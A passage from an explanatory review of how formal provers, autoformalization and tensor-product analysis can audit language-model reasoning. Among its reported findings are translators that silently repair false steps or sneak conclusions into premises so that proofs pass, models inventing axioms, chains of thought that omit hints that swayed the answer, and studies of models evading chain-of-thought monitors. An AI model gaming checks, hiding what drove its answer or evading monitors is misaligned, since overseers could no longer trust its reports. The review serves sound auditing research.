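Quan and colleagues tested the system on 100 examples from each of three collections: e-SNLI, which describes everyday scenes, and QASC and WorldTree, which contain science questions. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were valid before and after revision, and compares the system with the group's earlier one, Explanation-Refiner.

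| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 → 69 | 4 → 38 | 3 → 31 |
| New system, DeepSeek-V3 | 41 → 95 | 17 → 90 | 7 → 73 |
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 31 → 71 | 4 → 26 | 2 → 13 |
| New system, GPT-4o | 39 → 89 | 10 → 79 | 9 → 56 |

With DeepSeek-V3, the new system needed an average of 1.5 rounds on e-SNLI and 3.6 on WorldTree. Locating the failed step mattered most on the harder problems. When GPT-4o received only the fact that a proof had failed, its final success rate fell from 56% to 17% on WorldTree but only from 89% to 83% on e-SNLI.

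The final figures measure how often a model can construct an explanation that the prover accepts, not how often the original explanation was sound. The starting figures, which are much lower, are more useful to an auditor who wants to judge the reasoning as written. But they understate its quality, since some explanations fail only because they omit something obvious.

A higher success rate can also come with worse translations. One part of the system uses a language model to correct formulas that overuse "all", such as "all animals are mammals". Removing this part raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate on QASC from 90% to 93%, but human reviewers found more of these errors without it.

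### How much reasoning can a prover check?

None of these studies measures what share of ordinary reasoning a prover can check. VeriCoT's pass rates of 15% to 45% are the closest to such a measure. Depending on the model, 37% to 63% of the steps in Hu and colleagues' tests passed before LogicTrack intervened. Only 9% to 26% of the problems had both a right answer and a fully verified chain of reasoning.

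These figures don't separate reasoning that logic cannot express from reasoning that is wrong, incomplete or badly translated. Feng and colleagues report that ungrounded steps were the most common failure, so many of the rejected steps had a translation. The benchmarks also favour the method, because several consist of logic puzzles and the ProofWriter sample left out every question whose correct answer was "unknown". The share may be lower in everyday conversation.

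Sound reasoning sometimes fails the check in mathematics too. *LeanSide* (2026), which uses Lean to check proofs written in English, wrongly reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and marked another 4 as incomplete.

Some kinds of reasoning fall outside the refutation test however good the translation is:

| Kind of reasoning | Example | Why the test does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | "Nine in ten doctors here were vaccinated, so Ana probably was." | The premise allows for an unvaccinated Ana, and "probably" already concedes this. |
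| Default | "Doctors here are normally vaccinated, so Ana was." | Learning that Ana started work yesterday can undo the conclusion, but adding a premise never undoes an entailment. |
| Causal | "Ana was vaccinated because she treated Ben." | `treated(ana, ben) → vaccinated(ana)` is true if Ana was vaccinated for any reason at all. |

Richer logics can express some of these inferences, but the step checkers described here use classical logic. Zheng and colleagues first delete sentences containing words such as "possible" or "not necessarily", so their verdict covers only part of the text. VeriCoT keeps such steps and labels them untranslatable, so a reader can see which steps were not checked.

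*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the claims in an answer into six kinds. Mathematical, logical and temporal claims go to the solver Z3. Probabilistic, vague and common-sense claims, including those about causes and what typically happens, go to a panel of five language-model judges. The sorting was 94% accurate on 54 test claims, some of them deliberately misleading. For instance, "The score was 110 points" should go to Z3, and "the team gave 110% effort" to the judges.

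Sorting claims between the solver and the judges made a large difference on hard questions. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the full system scored 30.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions. It scored 15.2% when every claim went to the solver and 13.2% when every claim went to the judges. On ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, the judges added little. The system scored 91.0% with both checkers, 90.9% with the solver alone and 70.2% with the judges alone.

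Even claims that reach the solver can lose some of their meaning. To keep the problems easy to solve, VERGE replaces "every" where possible with a list of cases, one for each person or thing the text names. The rule about doctors and nurses then becomes four statements about Ana and Ben, which are enough to prove that Ana was vaccinated. But suppose a model infers that every doctor was vaccinated because Ana was vaccinated and Ben isn't a doctor. The solver would accept this inference, since it holds for the two people named, but the clinic may employ an unvaccinated doctor whom the text doesn't mention.

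VERGE combines its findings into one score. A claim counts 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, and 0.7 if it is merely consistent with the premises. The system accepts an answer that scores at least 0.75 and whose claims are consistent with each other. If the judges support every claim but the solver proves none, the answer scores 0.9 and can still pass. Singh and colleagues warn that users may therefore misread the word "verified" and recommend showing which claims the solver proved and which only the judges support.

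## What does a passed check leave unproved?

Even when every step passes, a solver has tested only the formulas. An auditor also wants to know whether each formula means what the original sentence meant, and whether the model reached its answer through the written argument. Researchers call both properties "faithfulness", although evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Mistranslations that still prove

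Suppose a model writes, "Everyone in the clinic was treated by someone, so there is one person who treated everyone." The conclusion does not follow. In a clinic of two people who treated only each other, everyone was treated by someone, but nobody treated everyone. A correct translation has the premise `∀x∃y treated(y, x)` and the conclusion `∃y∀x treated(y, x)`, and a solver will find this counterexample. If the translator swaps the quantifiers in the premise, the premise and the conclusion become the same formula, and any checker will accept the argument.

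A translator can also slip the conclusion in among the premises. Suppose the model reads that Ben treated Ana and concludes that Ana treated Ben. The translator might write this in Lean:

`theorem t (h₀ : treated ben ana) (h₁ : treated ana ben) :`
`  treated ana ben := h₁`

The proof consists of `h₁`, the premise the translator added. Lean correctly accepts it, because the theorem states only that if Ben treated Ana and Ana treated Ben, then Ana treated Ben.

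*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) lists four common kinds of mistranslation that survive type-checking: swapped quantifiers, missing premises, conclusions that are too general, and silently changed types. These accounted for 94% of the mistranslations that human reviewers labelled in a pilot study of 400 outputs. On graduate-level analysis, 19% of one leading translator's outputs changed the meaning.

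### Do translators repair the errors they should preserve?

An auditor needs a translator that preserves the model's mistakes, since the purpose of the check is to find them. Most tests of translators use only correct statements, so they cannot measure whether mistakes are preserved. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) also uses false statements.

They started with 1,179 mathematical solutions that human experts had marked error-free, and used GPT-5.2 to divide them into 12,784 checkable steps. GPT-5.2 then changed each step slightly to make it false. Three language models judged that 97.8% of these changes had worked, and human annotators who reviewed 219 of them agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments 95.9% of the time. Each translator received both versions of every step, and a prover tried to prove each resulting Lean statement and its negation.

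This method detects three kinds of failure:

- *Error induction:* the step is true, but the prover refutes its translation.
- *Silent correction:* the step is false, but the prover proves its translation.
- *No output:* the translator does not produce valid Lean.

Cornish and colleagues add half the first rate, half the second and all of the third to get a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations. They halve the first two because the first covers only true steps and the second only false ones. If a translator had rates of 4%, 30% and 6%, at least 2 + 15 + 6 = 23% of its translations would be unfaithful.

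The examples below show how a false step can become a provable statement.

| Translator | False step | Lean statement, in words | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | the translator corrected the result |
| GPT-5.2 | a line segment is 12 units long (it is 13) | 12 = 12 | the geometry is gone |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | change = amount paid + total cost | if change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | the conclusion is also a premise |
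| Kimina | if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it is 45) | the same, but x must be a natural number | no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | the same, for natural numbers n | Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so both sides are 0 |
| Qwen Plus | three equations follow from the problem (one of them does not) | some numbers satisfy the three equations | this is a much weaker claim |

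The first row matters for the bill that Ana sent Ben. Lean should catch the error in "3 × $40 = $130", but it can't if the translator writes the equation as `3 * 40 = 120`.

Cornish and colleagues tested four small translators trained for this task (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus). All four specialised translators often made silent corrections. Goedel made the most on the three harder collections of problems, but it was also the best of the four at keeping true steps true, and the only one that produced valid Lean more than 90% of the time on those collections. Its lower bound was therefore the best of the four, followed by StepFun's, with Kimina's and Herald's further behind.

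The general models made fewer silent corrections than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best lower bounds overall and beat Goedel on every collection. Claude's translations of true steps were proved most often, and Gemini's translations of false steps were refuted most often.

Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce provable statements also teaches them to repair false ones. The comparison may exaggerate this effect for two reasons. Each translator's silent correction rate is a share of all steps, so a translator that often produces invalid Lean has fewer chances to make a silent correction. The general models also had instructions not to correct errors, with examples of false statements translated as written.

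A second version of the test changed numbers and operators with simple rules instead of a language model. The outcomes differed by only 2.5 percentage points on average, but the share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 points on the harder collections. Cornish and colleagues think these cruder errors were easier to spot and fix. Some altered steps may also have remained true, as when a rule changes "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

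A low score on this measure does not show that a translator is faithful. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could turn every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 and still pass the test. The test would also miss a translator that swapped Ana and Ben throughout "Ana treated Ben, so someone treated Ben", because the argument would still be valid even though it now concludes that someone treated Ana.

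Translators do not necessarily make such changes to get a proof accepted. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested for this with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the paper found no sign of systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and the proof together. When the two tasks were separate, GPT-5 sometimes invented axioms while writing the proof, which can be detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a language model judge did not detect the errors.

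Unstated assumptions are also a problem outside mathematics and logic puzzles. *Know Your Limits* compared ways of deciding what real contracts entail. Having language models reason in a formal style was the most accurate method, but the models often relied on assumptions that were not in the contract. Translating the contracts for a solver gave stricter and more cautious answers.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

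Comparing a formula with a sentence requires knowing what the formula's symbols mean. For example, `treated(ana, ben)` means that Ana treated Ben if `treated(x, y)` stands for "x treated y", but that Ben treated Ana if it stands for "x was treated by y". Either convention works if the translator uses it consistently, but a translator that switches between them can reverse who treated whom.

*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey from October 2026, treats a full translation as a formula together with a list of symbols, an ordinary-language meaning for each symbol, and any background rules. Most systems produce only the formula and leave the rest implicit.

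The survey also finds weaknesses in how researchers score translations. Many check only whether the formulas lead to the right verdict about a conclusion, which can happen even when the formulas are wrong. Others use the LE score, which compares the formulas' truth tables but ignores their quantifiers. It would rate `∀x∃y treated(y, x)` and `∃y∀x treated(y, x)` as a perfect match. The survey recommends fixing the symbols and their meanings in advance, then testing whether the translation is logically equivalent to a reference formula.

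That test can mislead when the reference is wrong. The survey cites a review that found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas in FOLIO and another collection, MALLS, enough to distort models' scores substantially. Mathematical benchmarks have similar problems. *Ground False* examined 367 reference translations in ProofNet and found that 104 were false and another 100 were unfaithful in some other way, for a total of 56%. Only ProofNet's creators had judged whether these translations were faithful.

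A proof can be valid even when the statement it proves is a poor translation of the original problem. *ProofGate* rechecked 635 published Lean proofs, and all passed. On one benchmark, however, an automatic similarity measure flagged 15.2% of the formal statements as poor matches for the original problems.

### Comparing several translations

One response is to translate a problem several times. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-and-Prune*, combined this with a test that removes some faulty translations. Their system has six steps:

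1. A language model drafts a plan in English, listing the people or things involved and how to express each condition.
2. It writes a program for a solver from this plan.
3. It gets up to two attempts to repair a program that does not run.
4. The solver tests every answer option.
5. The system discards the program unless exactly one option fits.
6. The remaining programs vote.

Suppose a puzzle asks which of five doctors treated Ben. The check discards a program that accepts either Ana or Carla as the answer, because it must be missing a condition. It also discards a program that rules out all five doctors, because it must contain a contradiction.

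The main test was AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic questions from the US law school admission test. With GPT-4, a now outdated model, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 plan, with discarding | 36.4% |
| 20 plans, vote only | 45.1% |
| 20 plans, discarding and vote | 78.4% |

Voting alone helped little because many translations were faulty, and adding more did not fix that. Discarding made almost no difference on three easier collections, where accuracy was already above 98%. Discarding also matters less for stronger models. For example, Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.4% on AR-LSAT with this method and 95.7% with an ordinary chain of thought.

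Some wrong translations pass the check. In the run that Ni and colleagues analysed, the GPT-4 system got 51 questions wrong. On 19 of them, no translation passed, so the system gave no answer. On 16, only wrong translations passed, and on the other 16, wrong translations outvoted a right one. The system gave a wrong answer on 32 of the 211 questions it answered, or about 15%.

The method also requires knowing that exactly one option is correct, and an auditor checking a free-form argument does not have that information. Ni and colleagues measure whether the answers are right rather than whether the formulas match the text, so a mistranslation that happens to give the right answer counts as a success.

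A system can look at where two translations disagree instead of counting votes. The survey describes a method that uses a solver to check whether two candidate formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the solver produces a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a language model uses it to choose between them. For the two readings of the clinic sentence, this could be a situation where Ana and Ben treated each other. The model would then only have to decide whether "everyone was treated by someone" is true there. But if every candidate contains the same mistake, there will be no disagreement to examine.

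Back-translation translates the formula into English again. In one version the survey describes, that English is then translated into a second formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas match. This can miss a mistake in the original translation. If the translator swapped the quantifiers, the formula becomes "there is someone who treated everyone" in English, which translates back into the same wrong formula. A person or a language model still has to compare the new English sentence with the original, and HERMES uses a language model for this. Most people find English easier to read than Lean, but the errors in ProofNet show that a benchmark's expert authors can approve bad translations.

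### A certificate for each word

Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, avoid learned translation. They built a small categorial grammar inside Lean, in which every word has an entry giving its type and meaning. For "four is even", the entries are:

| Word | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| four | `NP` | `4` |
| is | `(NP\S)/ADJ` | `λp.λx.p(x)` |
| even | `ADJ` | `even` |

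Here `ADJ` is the type of adjectives, and `NP\S` is Lambek's notation for `S\NP`, the type of a phrase that needs a noun phrase on its left to form a sentence. Lean searches for a way to combine the entries and arrives at `even(4)`. The search also produces a certificate, a record of every entry and grammar rule it used, which an independent program or a person can inspect. A certificate for "Ana treated Ben" would show the meaning assigned to "treated" and the name that filled each of its blanks. The certificate for "Ben treated Ana" would show the same meaning with the names swapped.

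The certificate shows that the formula follows from the grammar and the word entries, and Lean checks that each entry's meaning has the right type. This type check is useful in practice. When Gordon and Matskevich rebuilt part of another group's lexicon in a proof assistant, they found entries whose meanings did not fit their types.

An entry can have the right type but the wrong meaning. Gordon and Matskevich point out that if someone defined "monotone" as a property that every function has, "addone is monotone" would be trivially provable. The certificate preserves the bad definition, but a person has to notice it. Ambiguity is another risk, because their system returns one reading without checking for others.

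Gordon and Matskevich tested the system on ten statements about sorting and collections from a programming textbook, after adding the necessary words. Seven of the statements already had English descriptions. Four of these worked as printed and three needed rewording, and Lean could not parse one of the reworded sentences without help. Gordon and Matskevich wrote the English for the other three statements. They left out one sentence, "multisets in a nested union can be swapped", because they thought most readers would not understand it from the words alone.

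This is far narrower than the range of language that models produce. A sentence with an unknown word gets no translation, which is safer than a wrong guess but would leave most ordinary text unchecked. Gordon's university lists only two Scopus citations of the paper, and there does not seem to be a larger version of the system. *GFLean* (2024) also translates English into Lean with a hand-written grammar and a small vocabulary. It uses a different tool, Grammatical Framework, and Gordon and Matskevich had warned that grammars written with it can easily produce unexpected readings.

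### The argument may not be the model's reason

Even a perfect translation captures only what the model wrote. Perrier nevertheless calls a well-typed chain of thought a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness", meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer. As evidence, Perrier compares typed programs with chains of thought. Every operation in the program matched a line of the chain of thought in 43% of cases, at least half did in another 38%, and fewer than half did in the remaining 19%. But the model wrote both texts, so this shows only that they agree. Perrier suggests the method could in principle be applied to a model's internal activity, which would be more direct evidence.

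The claim that formulas explain an answer is easier to defend when a separate program calculates the answer from them. In Draft-and-Prune, the solver's result determines each vote, so the formulas explain the system's answer, but they don't explain why the model chose them.

Direct tests show that models can leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Suppose a correct hint leads a model to answer that Ana billed Ben. The model could then write a valid argument from true premises that passes every check on the text, even though it would have answered differently without the hint.

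*Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, in which models answered questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A checker with accurate facts would reject at least one argument in each pair, but one that accepted the model's premises might pass both.

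An auditor can also edit the reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it. For example, they could change "Ana treated Ben" to "Ben treated Ana" partway through and let the model continue. If the model still concludes that Ana billed Ben, it probably wasn't relying on that line. Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests in 2023 and found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and relied on it very little in others.

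Written reasoning is better evidence when the model cannot do the task without it. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models working on such tasks needed substantial help to hide what they were doing. But the number of tasks that require written reasoning may be shrinking. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

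A checked argument can still justify its conclusion, whatever process produced it. If the clinic's billing rule and records are correct and the translation is accurate, then Ana billed Ben, even if the model's answer was a guess. That is enough for someone checking only this bill, but anyone deciding whether to let the model process the clinic's next thousand records also needs to know how it reached its answer, because a shortcut that works on one record may fail on the next.

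## Do a model's internal vectors have symbolic structure?

In the formula `treated(ana, ben)`, an auditor can see a predicate and two places, each holding a name. A hidden state has no visible parts like these, but its numbers might still follow a rule that pairs each person with a role. An auditor who knew the rule could check the vector for who treated whom, instead of relying on what the model writes.

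Researchers argued about this long before language models existed. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by arguing that thoughts have constituents, which the mind can recombine much as a speaker recombines words. They concluded that a neural network could match this ability only by implementing a symbol system. Other researchers expected networks to make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Paul Smolensky responded with the tensor product representation, a mathematical way to build vectors that have constituents. Language models now write fluent English. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues recall in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) that critics expected neural networks to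 fail at this task. But we can't tell from fluent output whether the vectors behind it have constituents.

### Binding people to roles by multiplication

A tensor product representation gives every filler and every role its own vector. Two numbers each are enough for Ana and Ben:

`ana = (1, 5)`, `ben = (3, 0)`, `agent = (1, 0)`, `patient = (0, 1)`

("Patient" again has its linguistic sense. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out.)

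Adding the two people gives (4, 5) for both sentences. Adding the role vectors as well gives (5, 6) for both, because the sum doesn't depend on which person has which role. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. For "Ana treated Ben", the representation is `ana ⊗ agent + ben ⊗ patient`.

| Sentence | Plain sum of people and roles | Sum of tensor products | Grid multiplied by `agent` |
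|---|---|---|---|
| Ana treated Ben | (5, 6) | rows (1, 3) and (5, 0) | (1, 5), which is Ana |
| Ben treated Ana | (5, 6) | rows (3, 1) and (0, 5) | (3, 0), which is Ben |

The last column shows unbinding, which recovers the filler of a given role. It multiplies each row of the grid by the role vector, number by number, and adds up the results. For "Ana treated Ben", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 5.

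With these simple role vectors, the grid stores the agent in its first column and the patient in its second. Other role vectors can mix the two people's vectors across the grid. If `agent` is (0.6, 0.8) and `patient` is (0.8, −0.6), the grid for "Ana treated Ben" has rows (3, −1) and (3, 4), and no row or column holds Ana's vector. Multiplying the grid by `agent` still returns her vector, (1, 5).

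Unbinding with the role vector itself works here because each role vector has length 1 and the two are at right angles. Suppose `agent` is (1, 0) and `patient` is (1, 1). Multiplying the grid by `agent` now returns (4, 5), the sum of Ana and Ben, so the binding is lost again. Multiplying by (1, −1) instead recovers the vector bound to `agent`, because the dot product of (1, −1) with `agent` is 1 and with `patient` is 0. Vectors like this exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

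A simpler scheme would also distinguish the two sentences, by giving "Ana as agent", "Ana as patient", "Ben as agent" and "Ben as patient" four unrelated vectors and adding the two that apply. For 1,000 people and two roles, this takes 2,000 vectors, while a tensor product representation needs only 1,002. And because the vectors for Ana as agent and Ana as patient are unrelated, knowing one doesn't help find the other. Experiments that look for constituents in a trained model have to rule this scheme out.

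Tensor products can bind a value to a role, but they don't check the value's type. The arithmetic allows "40 dollars" to be bound to the role of agent, although a typed notation would reject it as the agent of `treated`.

### Testing whether a network's vectors fit the formula

Smolensky proposed tensor products as a way to design networks, and some researchers still build them into networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky ask whether ordinary networks learn vectors of this form without being designed to. They call their method DISCOVER.

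1. The researchers guess which fillers and roles the network uses. For "Ana treated Ben", the roles might be subject, verb and object, or first, second and third word.
2. They set up the formula `W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b`. Each `f` is a filler vector and each `r` a role vector. `W` is a table of weights that stretches, rotates and resizes the grid into a vector of the right length, and `b` is a fixed vector added at the end.
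3. They collect the network's own vectors for many inputs and adjust the fillers, roles, `W` and `b` until the formula's results are as close to these vectors as possible.
4. They take new inputs, compute the formula's vectors for them, and put these in place of the network's own.
5. They let the rest of the network run and count how often its output is still right.

The last two steps make this a stricter test than a probe. A probe only has to pick out one property from a vector that contains many others, while DISCOVER has to reproduce everything in the vector that the network needs for its answer. DISCOVER can also fail, because its formula requires, for instance, that replacing Ben with Carla as the patient shift the vector by the same amount whoever the agent is, and an arbitrary network need not meet this requirement.

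The transformation `W` is there because a hidden state's fixed length may not match any convenient grid, and because a network could hold the same structure in a stretched or rotated form. Later parts of the network can easily undo such changes, so McCoy's team treats them as superficial.

### Small networks, then and now

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced the first version of the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018). They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time, to store a list of digits in a single vector and then write it out again. For networks that read from left to right, the formula's vectors produced the correct list more than 99% of the time. For networks that combined digits in a tree, the formula needed roles for positions in the tree. None of the six role schemes they tried fit networks that read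 the list from both ends.

They also tested four sentence encoders of the time, with much less encouraging results. Classifiers trained on the encoders' vectors gave similar answers whether the replacement vectors recorded word order or treated the sentence as a bag of words, in which every word has the same role. Judging entailment was a partial exception. For an encoder called SPINN, the classifier gave the same verdict on vectors with tree roles as on the originals 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a bag of words. Training on ordinary sentences apparently didn't require these encoders to record much structure.

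The 2026 study covers more kinds of network. It trained four designs, including two versions of the transformer (the design behind most language models), to copy a list of letters, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its two ends. A role scheme that counts each letter's position from both ends worked for all 12 combinations of design and task, with an average accuracy of 97.3% in the worst case and above 99% in the rest. A scheme that treats the list as a bag of letters, ignoring their order, did badly in every case.

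Two comparisons suggest that the method detects structure rather than fitting any vectors when given enough parameters. One role scheme defined a letter's role by its two neighbours. This gave the formula 729 roles to adjust instead of 21, but it always did worse. The team also trained networks to put lists in alphabetical order, a task where the original order doesn't matter. For these networks, a bag of letters, which ignores order, fitted at least reasonably well.

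However, a good fit does not show which role scheme the network uses. Positions counted from both ends include positions counted from the left, so a scheme that uses both will also fit a network that counts only from the left. A good fit also does not show that the network combines fillers and roles by multiplication. Researchers have proposed several other ways to combine them in vectors, and all the major ones are special cases of the formula once `W` is included. McCoy's team claims only that the networks use one of the methods the formula covers.

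### What the period at the end of a sentence holds

The team chose the hidden-state vector for the final period as a candidate representation of the whole sentence, because the period is the earliest token that can draw on every word. They took these vectors from five layers in each of seven open models, ranging from the old GPT-2-XL to GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B. All seven are far smaller than today's leading systems.

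Before fitting the formula, they checked that the period's vector contains enough information to reconstruct the sentence. They trained a separate network, here called the decoder, to reconstruct the text from that vector alone. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes for any model or layer. It usually reconstructed more than 85% of word lists and more than 50% of longer sentences, counting only word-for-word matches.

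They then gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead. When the formula used roles for subject, verb and object, the decoder again reconstructed every simple sentence correctly. "Ana treated Ben" has this form, so the vector for its period probably distinguishes it from "Ben treated Ana" in all seven models.

The longer sentences included passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, which made it possible to tell word order from grammar. Roles based on a word's position in the sentence fitted much better than roles based on its place in the grammatical structure. This could have been only because the decoder had to write the words in order, but the word-order roles still did better when new decoders were trained to write out a grammatical analysis. The vector at the period therefore seems to hold mainly a record of the words in sequence, from which a later computation can work out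 the grammar.

This is less convenient for an auditor than a logical form. In a record of word order, Ana comes first in "Ana treated Ben" and last in "Ben was treated by Ana", so an auditor also has to notice the passive to find the agent. A record of word order may also help explain why Denning and colleagues found that a sentence's vector was closer to that of the same sentence with the people swapped than to that of its passive version. The passive changes the word order and adds words, while the swap keeps the sentence's pattern. But Denning and colleagues studied other models, and no one has tested this explanation directly.

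The decoder also did better with the formula's vectors than with the real ones, although it had trained only on the latter. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, it reconstructed 96% of the longer sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the real ones. McCoy's team concludes that the real vectors follow the role-filler pattern only approximately. The decoder learned to rely on that pattern, which the formula's vectors follow exactly.

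They connect this to limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 position that neural networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. This differs from the view of Fodor and Pylyshyn, who thought a successful network would have to implement symbols exactly, and from the view of those who expected to do without symbols. The result fits limitivism well, but it doesn't show what the irregularities are. They could be noise, or they could be information, such as how plausible it is that a spy would help a poet, that the decoder didn't need but the model uses for other purposes.

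### Replacing nearly all of a model's input vectors

Since the researchers had trained the decoder themselves, the period experiments couldn't show that a language model uses the structure. A larger experiment let GPT-OSS produce the answers. It used six tasks:

- *arithmetic*, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- *syllogisms*, with four possible conclusions
- *code execution*, in which the model works out what a short Python program returns
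- *turning active sentences into passives*
- *changing the past tense to the present*
- *turning statements into yes/no questions*

The team replaced the vectors for every token in the problem, at all 25 layers they counted, and left unchanged only the vectors for the instructions and worked examples that were the same each time. They fitted one formula per layer for each task. The experiment took about 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, which is one reason they studied only one model this way.

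In the most successful role scheme, each token's vector is assumed to hold that token and all the earlier ones, and a word's role is assumed to depend on which token's vector holds it. In "Ana treated Ben", the vector for "treated" would contain two word-role pairs: Ana in the role "subject, as seen from the verb", and "treated" in the role of the verb itself. The vector for "Ben" would contain three pairs, with Ana in the role "subject, as seen from the object". This allows a word to have different effects on different neighbours.

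Under this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's vectors as with its own. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. With its own vectors, the model's accuracy was 76% on syllogisms, 94% on passives and more than 96% on the rest. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the vectors combine information from several tokens. Task-specific roles also beat roles based only on word order, though only slightly in the three grammar tasks. Unlike the period's vector, the full set of vectors seems to reflect grammatical structure as well as word order.

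These inputs are far more regular than ordinary text. The sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and every word was a single token. The researchers also designed the roles by hand for each task, including roles as specific as the second element of the list called y. In an earlier project on recurrent networks, Soulos and colleagues used a method that learned the roles automatically. A clinic's letters would need something similar, because nobody can list their roles in advance. The tensor product formula can also represent nested structures, such as "Carla believes that Ana treated Ben", by using one grid as a filler in another, but these experiments used only single words and symbols as fillers.

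The results also leave open how a model produces these vectors, since its layers do not normally compute tensor products. Smolensky and colleagues designed a modified transformer by hand that can apply a pattern such as "x was V by y" → `V(y, x)` after seeing one example. Given "the program was translated by the compiler" and `translated(compiler, program)`, it can turn "Ben was treated by Ana" into `treated(Ana, Ben)`. They chose every connection, so they know exactly how the network does this. Their design shows that a transformer of this kind can process symbols, but trained models may do it differently.

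### Moving a word from one role to another

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, a researcher should be able to change individual pairs without affecting the others. For example, they could turn "Ana treated Ben" into "Ben treated Ana" by subtracting Ana as agent and Ben as patient, then adding Ben as agent and Ana as patient. In the two-number example, this changes the grid with rows (1, 3) and (5, 0) into the one with rows (3, 1) and (0, 5).

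*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports edits like this in GPT-OSS. The researchers used the fitted formula to choose which pairs to subtract and add, edited every token and layer where the formula predicted a change, and checked whether the model answered as if the input had been different. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. The table gives some of the more successful kinds.

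| Edit | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a number | −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers in an expression | | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list to another | | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | "The economists stopped the polite tourists" becomes "The polite economists stopped the tourists" | 98.0% |
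| Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause in the same way | | 95.8% |

Moving the relative clause is a demanding test because it can require the model to change a verb from singular to plural. GPT-OSS has no built-in vectors for word positions in its hidden states, so these edits cannot have worked by changing such vectors.

An edit that moves an adjective could still be moving it from, say, the fifth word to the eighth, without any regard to grammar. The team tested this with pairs of sentences:

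- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian."
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian."

Each edit was meant to move "popular" from the fifth position to the eighth, so that it describes the librarian. The change in word order is the same in both sentences, but the adjective ends up on the object in the first and inside a phrase that describes the object in the second. If the edits worked by word order alone, the edit for either sentence would work on the other. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time when applied to the sentence they were meant for. For sentences like these, with prepositional phrases, edits meant for the other sentence succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, such mismatched edits sometimes worked much more often, in one case 61% of the time. The model's vectors therefore distinguish grammatical positions, but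 not always cleanly.

Success also depended on how many tokens the researchers edited. Editing only a word's own vectors was usually almost enough to replace it with another word, but was much less successful at changing the word's role, because later tokens also carry information about the role. A monitor that reads only Ana's token might therefore identify Ana reliably but miss whether she treated someone or was treated.

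### Do fillers and roles have vectors of their own?

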